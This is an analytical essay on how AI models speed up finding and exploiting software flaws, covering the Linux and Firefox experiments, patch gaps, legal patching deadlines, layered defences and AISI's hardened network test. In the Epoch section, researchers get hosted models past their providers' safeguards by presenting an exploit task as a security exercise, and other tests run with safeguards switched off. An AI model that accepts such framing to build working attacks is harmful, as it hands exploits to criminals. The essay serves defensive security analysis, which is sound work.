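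An attacker's main advantage is needing only one flaw. OpenAI spent $1.2 million to find 948 flaws in the Linux run, but judging by the average cost, someone with the same model who wanted a single way in might have paid about $1,280. The attacker can also skip the slow parts, such as removing duplicates, agreeing on a severity score and persuading a volunteer that the patch is safe. False alarms waste little more than computing time, because the attacker can discard any doubtful candidate.

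The outcome then depends partly on timing. OpenAI's model was not public when it scanned the kernel, and AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag would put comparable open-weight models between March and June 2027. At a steady 61 fixes every ten days, the kernel's maintainers would need about 155 days, or five months, to fix all 948 flaws. This estimate is very rough because OpenAI reported the most serious flaws first, later ones may be quicker or slower to fix, and some of the 61 fixes came from people who had never seen OpenAI's reports. Still, it suggests that the repairs would take roughly as long as the lag, which leaves little spare time for projects with fewer maintainers than Linux.

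### Whether flaws run out

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, attackers end up with no flaws to exploit because the program has only ten. If the supply of flaws is practically endless, each repair barely affects the attacker.

OpenAI's two Linux runs are discouraging on this point. Kernel developers had three months between the July and October runs to fix flaws, yet the newer model found more than five times as many as the older one. Code in which one model finds no more flaws can evidently still contain many that the next model finds. Mythos likewise found old flaws in OpenBSD, which experts and fuzzers had been examining for decades.

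Alexei Starovoitov maintains the part of the Linux kernel that lets small programs run safely inside it. In November Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, passed on a hopeful claim from Starovoitov that fixes for that part were now arriving faster than new reports of flaws. Torvalds thought that most other areas had not reached that point. If so, the backlog there is shrinking, which could be because flaws are getting rarer or because people are fixing them faster. A better model could also cause reports to rise again.

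New code also adds new flaws. Suppose each release of a program adds 100 flaws, and defenders then find and fix half of all the flaws present. The number left after each round of repairs settles at 100. If they fix 90% each time, it settles at about 11. So even very good scanning wouldn't eliminate flaws, but it could make them rare enough that an attacker has to search much longer for one.

Overlap between searchers gives a rough way to estimate how many flaws remain. Biologists count fish by catching some, marking them, throwing them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. If one team finds 100 flaws in a program, a second team finds 80, and 40 are the same, the second team has found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it finds about 40% of all flaws, the program has roughly

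100 × 80 / 40 = 200

flaws in total, of which the two teams have missed 60. With only 4 flaws in common, the same formula gives 2,000, and the teams have missed more than 1,800. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Two teams with similar models will tend to find the same easy flaws, so the formula will make the pool look smaller than it is.

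### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Repairing a flaw hinders an attacker only if the attacker was using it or would have found it. Well before language models could find flaws, researchers tried to measure how often this is the case, because governments wanted to know whether keeping a flaw secret for spying left their own citizens exposed.

The two best-known estimates of how often different people find the same vulnerability were published in 2017, and they disagree. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, of the research organisation RAND, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection and estimated that after a year, outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a given stockpile. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities reported in widely used software, including browsers and Android phones,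 and estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. Some of the difference may arise because the RAND collection contained flaws that skilled people had chosen to keep and use, while public bug databases contain many that are easier to find.

If an attacker has 100 secret flaws, other people would expose about six of them in a year at the RAND rate, or 15 to 20 at the higher rate. Either way the attacker keeps most of them, which is why finding more flaws once seemed a weak defence against an intelligence agency with a large stock.

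AI probably raises these rates, though it is hard to say by how much. Attackers and defenders often use the same models, and both can cheaply repeat a search until it finds most of what a model can find. However, Semgrep's results show that different models can miss different flaws, and when there are more flaws to find, two searchers are less likely to find the same one. The Linux figures come close to a modern measurement because kernel developers worked independently on some of the flaws that OpenAI found, but the published counts combine that work with responses to OpenAI's own reports.

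Even a high rate does not protect everyone. If defenders find each of an attacker's flaws with probability r, and the attacker has k of them, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − r^k

assuming that the discoveries are independent. With r at 90%, someone who has found a single flaw has a 10% chance of still having a usable one after the defenders' search. Someone with ten flaws has a 65% chance. Scanning and repairing is therefore a much better defence against a petty criminal who rents a few hours of computing than against a state that has been collecting flaws for years.

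Rediscovery can also help attackers when defenders have found a flaw but not yet fixed it. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes repairing a flaw in a web library for the programming language OCaml. Madhavapeddy's AI agents could find the flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, without the patch. Attempts to use the flaw appeared in Madhavapeddy's server logs within minutes of the proposed fix going online, before a new version was available to install. The agents' success fits the AISLE and Semgrep tests, in which models that missed a flaw in a whole file spotted it when pointed to the right function. The 299 Linux flaws under public discussion may therefore be easier for attackers to find than they were before OpenAI's run.

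## Getting a published fix onto machines before attackers use it

Attackers can find a flaw by studying its fix. Suppose a program copies each user's name into a space that holds 64 characters but never checks how long the name is. The fix is one line of code that rejects longer names. Anyone who compares the old version with the new one can work out from that line that a long name breaks the old version. Programmers call this comparison patch diffing. It works on source code and, with more effort, on compiled programs whose source code is private.

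An N-day is a publicly known flaw that the maintainers have fixed but that remains on machines that have not updated. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users' machines.

Patch diffing used to be slow work for specialists, which gave everyone else time to update. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives some examples. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking equipment, took about two weeks. Of 25 N-days that the security firm Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took attackers a month or more to exploit. An organisation that updated its computers every month therefore had a fair chance of installing a fix before attackers exploited the flaw.

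### How a fix reaches a machine

Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so security fixes appear in the public code days or weeks before most users can install them. Developers try not to draw attention to these fixes and describe them as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). Mozilla also keeps the bug reports behind the fixes private until most users have updated, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. These measures hide fixes fairly well from a person who has no time to read every change to the browser, but a model can read them all.

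The fix then waits for a release. Firefox now has a major release every two weeks, and each version first spends two weeks in public testing, according to OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026). A fix that goes only into the development version would wait two to four weeks, unless developers copy it into one of the smaller updates in between. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 flaws, of which Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) counts 108 as high severity.

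Microsoft keeps the Windows source code private, so attackers normally see a fix only when customers do. It releases most Windows fixes on the second Tuesday of the month and the most urgent ones sooner.

Large organisations usually try an update on a small group of computers first, so that a faulty one does limited damage. Under Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing this process, an update typically takes seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's devices. A computer may still run the old code until it restarts, and Autopatch doesn't force a restart until day 11. Firefox downloads updates in the background and needs only a restart of the browser, but a user can put that off for a month by leaving the browser open.

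A fix to a shared component can also leave other companies' products exposed until those companies release their own fixes, so their customers have to wait for two fixes in a row. PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world, is also a component of other software. Its maintainers fixed two serious flaws in October 2026. By 28 October, Security NEXT had reported that attackers were exploiting a flaw nicknamed PHP2Shell, while Palo Alto Networks was still releasing corrected versions of its firewall software.

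Some machines never get the fix, such as a router whose maker has stopped issuing updates or a server everyone has forgotten.

### How fast a model can turn a fix into an attack

In June 2026 Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how much of the old delay remained. They collected 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the program code inside web pages. Each model received the code change, Mozilla's severity rating and copies of the software from before and after the fix. It did not receive the bug report or the test Mozilla's developers wrote to check the fix. Such a test can show how to trigger the flaw.

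The model first had to find an input that crashed the old copy but not the new one, and then turn the crash into a working exploit. To check the exploit, the researchers put a random secret in a file that the JavaScript code should not have been able to reach. They counted a success only if the exploit read the secret on the old copy and failed to on the new one.

Mythos Preview crashed 14 of the 18 and built working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. The median gap between a fix becoming public and its release was 19 days, so an attacker would typically have had more than two weeks before ordinary users could install the fix. Opus 4.8, the best of the public models in the test, built only two exploits.

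The researchers then gave the models 21 fixes to the Windows kernel without any source code. Mythos Preview again produced eight exploits, at an average cost of about $2,000, and each let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be attacked. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and fully exploited one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Organisations that use these ratings to decide which updates can wait may be delaying the wrong ones.

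These results overstate what most criminals could have done in June. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview and switched off its models' safeguards for the test. The Firefox exploits worked on the JavaScript component alone, without the full browser's protections. The Windows exploits need an attacker who already has some access to the machine. Attackers must also find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

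Four months later, researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, used an open-weight model to attack the full browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how they gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and only the information that was public on the day that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. It then worked alone, deciding which changes mattered for security and how to combine them. Its goal was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

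GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attempt had a limit of 48 hours, the fastest took about 12, and a successful attack cost roughly $1,000 in computing. The researchers ran the model through companies that host it, including its maker Z.ai, and no company's safeguards stopped them. They had presented the task as a security exercise, which a criminal could also do.

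The $1,000 excludes most of the spending on the Firefox work, which cost more than $100,000 in total, including early tests and building a realistic offline copy of the environment. A criminal starting from nothing would have to repeat some of that work, though only once.

Against the most recent versions, the public fixes were not enough, and GLM-5.3 also needed a separate flaw that nobody had published. KIberblick reports that the model found this flaw again in every attempt. The experiment therefore partly measures how well GLM-5.3 finds zero-days. Faster delivery of published fixes would have removed the part of these attacks that relied on those fixes, but the attacker would still have had the unpublished flaw. Epoch told Mozilla about that flaw and Firefox 159 closed it, which should make similar attacks harder.

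The researchers spent about $100,000 more on Google's Chrome and never got a comparable attack to work. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. But the failure does show that a method that works reliably on one browser may fail on another.

Firefox was already updating quickly during the experiment, releasing six versions in 40 days, or one every 6.7 days on average. If an attacker started work the day each version came out and needed the full two days, the attack would be ready for the remaining 4.7 days. For about $6,000 plus setup costs, the attacker would have had a working attack on the current Firefox about 70% of the time.

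In November, Google reported that hackers were using language models and AI agents to reverse-engineer security patches, according to the Associated Press story *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

### Counting the days of exposure

A machine is exposed from the moment an exploit is ready until the fix arrives. Counting both from the day the fix becomes public,

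days exposed = delivery time − exploit time

or zero if the fix arrives first. Delivery time includes the wait for a release and the time that installation takes.

Suppose a fix becomes public just after a release and has to wait for the next one. Installation then takes seven days, as it does for 90% of devices under Windows Autopatch. The table compares three times for developing an exploit: 30 days for a specialist, two days (Epoch's limit) and half a day (roughly Epoch's fastest).

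| Release schedule | Delivery time | Exposure, 30-day exploit | Exposure, 2-day exploit | Exposure, half-day exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 37 days | 7 days | 35 days | 36.5 days |
| Weekly | 14 days | 0 days | 12 days | 13.5 days |
| Daily | 8 days | 0 days | 6 days | 7.5 days |

When attackers needed a month to write an exploit, weekly releases were fast enough. If they need only two days and installation takes a week, even daily releases leave machines exposed for six days. Going from monthly to weekly releases removes 23 days of exposure, but going from weekly to daily removes only six more. A software maker that kept weekly releases but cut installation from seven days to two would remove five days, almost as much as switching to daily releases would.

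Even faster models would add little exposure, since cutting the exploit time from two days to half a day adds only a day and a half. Better models may still do more damage by exploiting a larger share of the fixed flaws. Even a low success rate matters when a release fixes this many flaws. If a model had an independent 2% chance of exploiting each of the 167 flaws fixed in Firefox 159, it would have a 97% chance of exploiting at least one.

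The calculation stops when 90% of devices have the fix. In a company with 10,000 computers, that leaves 1,000 vulnerable, and a spy may need only one of them.

### Shortening the gap

If a fix stays private until its release, attackers cannot study it during the wait. If installation then takes seven days and building an exploit takes two, machines are exposed for five days on any release schedule, slightly less than with daily releases of public fixes. But secrecy does not protect against someone who has already found the flaw, and it is awkward for projects whose volunteers review each other's code in public. It may also become less effective, because attackers can compare finished programs, as Mythos Preview did with Windows. Epoch has not tested whether open-weight models can do this too.

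*Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) describes several measures Mozilla has tried. Mozilla halved the time between major releases and moved to weekly updates. It has also gone back to withholding the tests that accompany security fixes until users can install the fix, and it plans to stagger fixes to different layers of the browser. An attacker usually needs one flaw to run code inside the process that displays a page and another to break out of it, so Mozilla wants to avoid having fixes for both kinds of flaw public but undelivered at the same time.

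Epoch's researchers also advise against publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. But spreading out the fixes works only if the flaws not yet published are hard to find, and GLM-5.3 found one on its own. Mozilla hopes that its own searches with stronger models will make such flaws rare. Since February, its developers have released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025.

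A browser maker can get fixes onto users' machines only so fast. Mozilla still wants a few days of testing before each release, and it can't make people restart their browsers to apply an update.

### How fast organisations patch

Most organisations take much longer than the weekly schedule in the table. The typical time to fully resolve a flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in the latest annual breach report from the telecoms company Verizon, according to CIS's *Security Stagflation*. An organisation that takes 43 days is exposed for 13 days if an exploit takes 30 days to develop, and for 41 days if it takes two. The median organisation also had about 50% more critical flaws to deal with than a year earlier.

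In the same report, Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a flaw, which overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. Verizon's researchers attributed the rise more to organisations failing to keep up with patching than to attackers using AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) dates the incidents to between November 2024 and October 2025, before Mythos Preview or GLM-5.3 came out.

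Well before models could help, attackers were exploiting flaws faster than organisations patched them. Organisations took an average of 55 days to fix half of all critical flaws after patches became available, while the median time to detect mass exploitation was five days, according to Telecompetitor's coverage of an earlier edition of Verizon's report.

### Deadlines in law

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. A directive it issued in 2021 ordered civilian federal agencies to fix each listed flaw by a set date, which for recent flaws is two weeks after listing by default. The catalogue helps organisations choose what to fix first, since attackers never use most flaws. But CISA lists a flaw only after somebody has noticed an attack, so the agencies' two weeks begin after attackers have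 compromised at least one victim.

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, which certifies basic security, counts its deadline from an earlier point, the release of the fix. Organisations then have 14 days to install it if the flaw is serious. If attackers develop an exploit in two days, an organisation that takes all 14 is exposed for 12 days while still following the rules.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on manufacturers instead. It covers most products with software that connect to a network or another device. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. From December 2027, manufacturers must also repair flaws without delay and provide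 free security updates, normally for at least five years.

The reporting duty should help authorities to warn other users sooner, but it doesn't require anyone to install a fix. While EU lawmakers were negotiating the act in 2023, dozens of security experts objected that it would give many government bodies information about flaws that nobody had yet fixed. Intelligence agencies might misuse that information, or hackers might steal it. These risks grow if a model can find a flaw from a rough description, as Madhavapeddy's agents did.

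The five-year support rule may do more good than the 24-hour rule, because a deadline doesn't help the owner of a router that has no fix.

### When the update causes the outage

On 17 November 2026, an internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified communications went offline. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the patching that followed October's warning about PHP, saying it had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected. The NSA mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance, which is compatible with Clayton's account. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that several other sources also linked the outage to PHP patching.

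The network appeared to be working again by 20 November, according to *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A US official told Skinner and Miller, in *NSA Down*, that the agency's critical capabilities kept running throughout. Rushing the fixes therefore led to a few embarrassing days, but delaying them would have left systems with flaws of a kind that attackers were already exploiting elsewhere. On the day the network went down, US authorities were urging organisations to install another urgent fix, for a Java flaw that a security startup had found with the help of AI.

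Several other outages happened around the same time as the NSA's, but there is little reason to blame them on security patching. Microsoft traced its 11 November outage partly to a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and did not say what the fix was for. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for its outage. One outage attributed to patching, along with the "some limited outages and service delays" that the Associated Press reported from the PHP work, is not enough to estimate how often hurried patching goes wrong.

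The worst case on record was in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company had sent it to customers everywhere at once. Sending it to 1% of them first and waiting a few hours would have exposed the fault with far fewer crashes, so a very short staged rollout is usually worth the delay, even when attackers are quick.

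Whether a longer delay is worthwhile depends on the machine. Suppose a hospital could install an update on a server today, with a 2% chance of causing an outage, or test it for a week and reduce that chance to 0.5%. If an outage costs £100,000, testing saves £1,500 on average, but it leaves the server exposed for another seven days. If a break-in would cost £2 million and has a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening each day, the delay costs £700 on average, and the hospital should test first. If AI makes a break-in five times as likely, the delay costs £3,500, and the hospital should install the update today.

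These numbers are invented, but the example shows why one deadline for every machine makes little sense. Installing the fix sooner becomes the better choice when the daily risk rises above about 1 in 9,300. The risk to a public web server may be well above that while attackers are exploiting the flaw, and the risk to a payroll computer on a closed network may be far below it. Being able to undo an update quickly is also a reason to install it sooner, because any outage it causes will be shorter.

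### Hospitals, factories and routers

A hospital's MRI scanner is harder to update than its receptionist's computer. The manufacturer has to check that the scanner still works properly with the new software, and often only the manufacturer can install it. The scanner also has patients booked all day. Industrial control systems have similar problems, and some can stop for maintenance only on fixed dates. Epoch's researchers are particularly worried about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months to arrive.

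Faster exploits increase exposure proportionally less for these machines than for a browser. If a factory updates its controllers once a year, a new fix waits about 180 days on average. Assuming an exploit used to take 30 days and now takes two, the controllers' exposure has risen from 150 days to 178. Under the weekly schedule in the table, exposure rose from zero to 12 days. Devices that are updated slowly were already exposed for most of the year, so something other than prompt patching must have protected them.

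Part of that protection probably came from the cost of writing an exploit for an unusual machine, as with the unpopular software that Carlini and colleagues discuss. If a model can do the work for $1,000 or $2,000, a particular model of infusion pump or water-pump controller becomes a more worthwhile target. Neither experiment tested such devices, so it is unclear how well the results apply to them. An attacker must also obtain the device's software, and may need the device itself to test an exploit.

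The law helps only partly. The Cyber Resilience Act leaves out medical devices, which have their own EU rules. Since 2023, US law has required companies seeking approval for a new internet-capable medical device to have a plan for issuing security updates, including urgent ones. But hospitals keep equipment for a long time, so many machines now in use are older than the rule.

When a device cannot get a fix quickly, its owner can make the flaw harder to reach. A hospital can put its scanners on a separate network that accepts connections only from the few computers that need them, or install a filter that blocks the kind of message that triggers the flaw. The WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts two months after Microsoft released the fix, is good evidence for this approach. The UK's National Audit Office concluded that properly managed firewalls would have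 protected even the trusts that had not installed the fix. But the hospital has to know which devices it owns and what each one connects to, and it can't cut off a scanner completely if doctors need to see the images.

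## Defences that work against flaws nobody has found

Keeping a scanner on its own network protects it from flaws that the manufacturer has been slow to fix and from flaws that nobody has reported yet. Other defences also work without anyone knowing which flaw an attacker will use. Such defences become more valuable as models get better at finding new flaws, because developers can patch a flaw only after someone finds it.

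Suppose a hospital receptionist opens a PDF from an attacker. The file triggers an unknown flaw in the PDF reader, and the attacker's code starts running inside the reader. It then breaks out, takes over the computer, collects passwords, moves on to the servers and encrypts the patient records for ransom. The hospital has a chance to stop the attack at each of these steps.

### Removing a class of flaws

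The flaw in the PDF reader might be a memory-safety error, such as copying a name into a space for 64 characters without checking its length. In C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and browsers, a 70-character name overwrites whatever is stored next to that space. An attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully can sometimes take control of the program. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the program checks the length automatically and stops if the name doesn't fit. The attacker may still crash the program but can't take it over this way.

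The best figures come from Google's Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones. By Android 13, about 21% of new low-level code was in Rust, and Google (2022) knew of no memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android's 1.5 million lines of Rust. Across Android as a whole, such vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. It also estimates that Rust code has about a thousandth as many memory-safety vulnerabilities as the same amount of C and C++ code. That ratio is rough, because there are so few flaws in the Rust code that one or two more would change it a lot.

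Google achieved most of this by writing new code in Rust and leaving much of the old code alone. The strategy works well if years of testing and repair have already removed most of the flaws in old code. That assumption is less safe now that models can find 27-year-old flaws. Google's November 2026 updates fixed more than 200 Android vulnerabilities of all kinds (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). If many of this year's discoveries are old memory errors, their share of vulnerabilities could rise above 20% again even though new code is getting safer.

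Switching to Rust may take less work than it seems. Google has to undo Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and reviewing them takes 25% less time. Part of the difference could come from programmers choosing Rust for newer and tidier parts of the system. Converting a large old program can still take years.

Rust also lets programmers turn off some of its checks in sections marked "unsafe", which they need for tasks such as controlling hardware. *Rust in Android* describes a memory-safety flaw in one of these sections that developers caught before release. Android's memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs, had its own protection against that kind of error. No language prevents mistakes of logic, such as writing a hospital booking system that gives out records without checking who is asking.

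### Making a flaw harder to use

Old C code will be around for decades, so chips and compilers (the tools that turn source code into a program a computer can run) add protections against errors that remain in it. When a program calls one of its own functions, it stores the address to return to afterwards. Attackers often try to overwrite that address to send the program somewhere else. A shadow stack keeps a second copy where ordinary code can't change it, and the processor stops the program if the copies differ. Control Flow Guard, a Windows feature, checks certain jumps against a list of permitted destinations.

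These protections need recent processors or newly compiled software, and they can slow programs slightly. An attacker can also bypass them without diverting the program, for example by changing the stored value that marks a user as an administrator.

The Windows experiment by Xiao and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much such obstacles help. To turn a crash into control of the machine, a model had to get past the protections in the Windows kernel. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each triggered 13 of the 21 flaws and Opus 4.8 triggered 15, but none of the three took control. Opus 4.8 came close several times. Mythos Preview triggered 18 and took control with eight of them. The experiment had no unprotected version of Windows for comparison, so some failures may have had other causes, but the weaker models did stop at the step where the protections apply.

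A sandbox runs risky code with very few permissions. A sandboxed PDF reader can display the receptionist's file, but it has to go through a more trusted part of the program to open other files or start other software. The attacker then needs a second flaw to get out. Splitting up a program this way uses more memory, and splitting up an old one takes a lot of engineering. The sandbox fails if the trusted part or the underlying operating system has a flaw. Some of the 948 flaws from OpenAI's Linux run might help an attacker escape, although a strict sandbox blocks many of the requests needed to reach them. GLM-5.3 got through all of Firefox's layers, but the same researchers had no success with Chrome.

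Layered defences work well while each layer is strong, because an attacker's chances of passing each layer multiply. If an attacker has a 20% chance of getting past each of three independent layers, the chance of passing all three is 0.8%. If a better model raises the chance at each layer to 80%, the chance of passing all three rises to 51%, which is 64 times higher. A fourth layer of the same quality would only lower it to 41%. Against a strong model, a hospital gains more from one barrier that the model can rarely pass than from several that it usually passes.

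### Limiting what an attacker can reach

Once the attacker controls the receptionist's computer, the damage depends on what that computer can reach. Under least privilege, each person and program has only the permissions their work requires, so the receptionist can book appointments but can't install software or delete backups. Segmentation divides the network into zones and blocks most traffic between them. If a hospital divides 2,000 computers into 40 equal zones, an infected computer can attack only the 49 others in its zone, instead of all 1,999, until the attacker finds a way across.

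Both measures cost little to buy but take a lot of work to run. Somebody has to find out which systems need to communicate and update the rules as those needs change. Staff ask for exceptions, which tend to stay in place after they are no longer needed. An administrator who uses one powerful account everywhere can also undo both measures by logging in to an infected computer, where the attacker may be able to steal that login. Many organisations therefore give administrators a separate computer used only for administrative work.

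An attacker may not need a software flaw if somebody gives away a password. Codes sent by text message help only a little, because a fake login page can collect the code too and pass it on immediately. With a passkey or a physical security key, the device instead signs a request from the website, using a secret that never leaves the device. The signature is valid only for that site's real address, so a fake site gets nothing it can use. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had had their work accounts successfully phished since early 2017, when it began requiring physical keys. There was no comparison group, but it seems very unlikely that a company that size would have had the same result with passwords.

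Security keys cost money to buy and replace, and some old systems accept only passwords. Malicious software on an employee's computer can take over a session after login, and a caller might persuade the help desk to register a new key. Keys for staff also don't protect the passwords that programs use to log in to each other, which developers sometimes leave in published code.

Stolen and exposed logins are a large part of the problem. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and attributes the lower cost of attacks partly to cheap, capable open models. But it found that none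 of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). For now, the familiar precautions probably stop a good share of attacks that use public models.

### Limiting the loss with backups

Backups help at the last step, after the attacker has encrypted the records. At least one copy should be offline or impossible to alter through the network, because an attacker with administrator rights will usually try to delete the backups first.

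A backup reduces the ransom an attacker can demand. Suppose a company loses £50,000 for each day its systems are down. Rebuilding them from scratch would take 40 days and cost £2 million, so the company might be tempted to pay a ransom of up to that amount. If it can restore them from a backup in six days, the loss is £300,000 and the most it should consider paying falls by 85%. The backup lowers V, the value of a successful attack, by the same amount however capable the attacker's model is.

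The company has to pay for storage and for staff to practise restoring the data. Without practice, it may discover during an attack that the backup is incomplete or that restoring it takes six weeks. It also loses any changes made since the last backup. Ransomware gangs have adapted by stealing files before encrypting them, and a backup does not protect against their threats to publish what they stole.

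### A hardened network with nobody watching

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, AISI describes a test of many of these defences together. Three OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which, unlike AISI's earlier simulations, had no deliberate way in. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the network took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps.

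The network belonged to an imaginary company that did sensitive commercial research. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) describes separate zones for office work, management and research, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. The network also had endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious behaviour on a computer and tries to block it. The models began on a machine connected to the network but had no login. Their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research zone.

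| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes out of 12 is strong evidence about this one network, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed all 12 times only about one time in 20. Both Astra models formed guesses about how the defences behaved, tested those guesses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

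Because of a mistake in the router's settings, the models had more help than AISI intended. They could make their connections appear to come from inside the network, and so reach protected servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The test is therefore a poor guide to how well the intended separation would have held, though it may be a fairly good guide to real networks, where people also make mistakes in router settings. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it.

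AISI also tested the models with their safeguards off, on a network that lacked some ordinary defences. The computers didn't have the latest patches, and AISI had to turn off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps login secrets in an isolated part of memory, because the feature didn't work well with the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search through.

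The hardened network did withstand GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July. The model failed every attempt, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Other models defeated the same network easily a few months later, and open-weight models may soon do so too. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, but cautions that this doesn't predict whether they will match the biggest recent jumps. AISI spent about that long building Zero Energy, so a company that starts a similar project today might finish it just as the design stops providing enough protection.

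*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reached a more reassuring conclusion about hardening. It found that the model could exploit serious flaws in many targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy had a faulty router. OpenAI nevertheless uses the word to define its "Critical" level of hacking ability, which includes carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI considers its own results to support that rating for both Astra models.

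The NCSC responded by advising organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Taking an unneeded service offline is one of the few defences that no model can defeat with more reasoning, because attackers can no longer reach any flaw in that service, including those nobody has found.

### What changes when somebody fights back

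Zero Energy's endpoint protection ran automatically, but no security team investigated alerts or shut the intruder out. A model could therefore keep trying new approaches for 15 hours, and each failure used up only time and computing.

When defenders respond to alerts, each failed attempt adds to the attacker's risk of being stopped. Suppose each action on a network has a 10% chance of alerting someone who stops the attack. An attacker who knows exactly what to do and needs ten actions gets through 35% of the time, while one who has to experiment and takes 50 actions gets through 0.5% of the time. Monitoring should therefore be most effective against attackers who work by trial and error, which is how the Astra models solved Zero Energy.

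The response also has to be quick. An attack that starts at six on a Friday evening and takes 15.4 hours is over by half past nine on Saturday morning, so a company that reads its alerts on Monday will learn of the theft too late to stop it. Security tools often slow the response by reporting the steps of one attack as separate minor alerts, which somebody then has to connect.

Researchers have known about this gap in their tests for some time. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) wrote that conventional hacking tests represent defensive monitoring poorly, among other weaknesses. AISI's comparison of open and closed models also used networks with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert. Zero Energy added automatic protection but still had no one to respond.

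There is some evidence that the newest models have improved less at evading detection than at breaking in. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, Irregular's score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%, while the score for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. These scores are averages over short exercises, and 52% does not mean that a real security team would catch half of all attacks. But if the pattern holds, spending on detection will stay useful for longer than additional spending on keeping attackers out.

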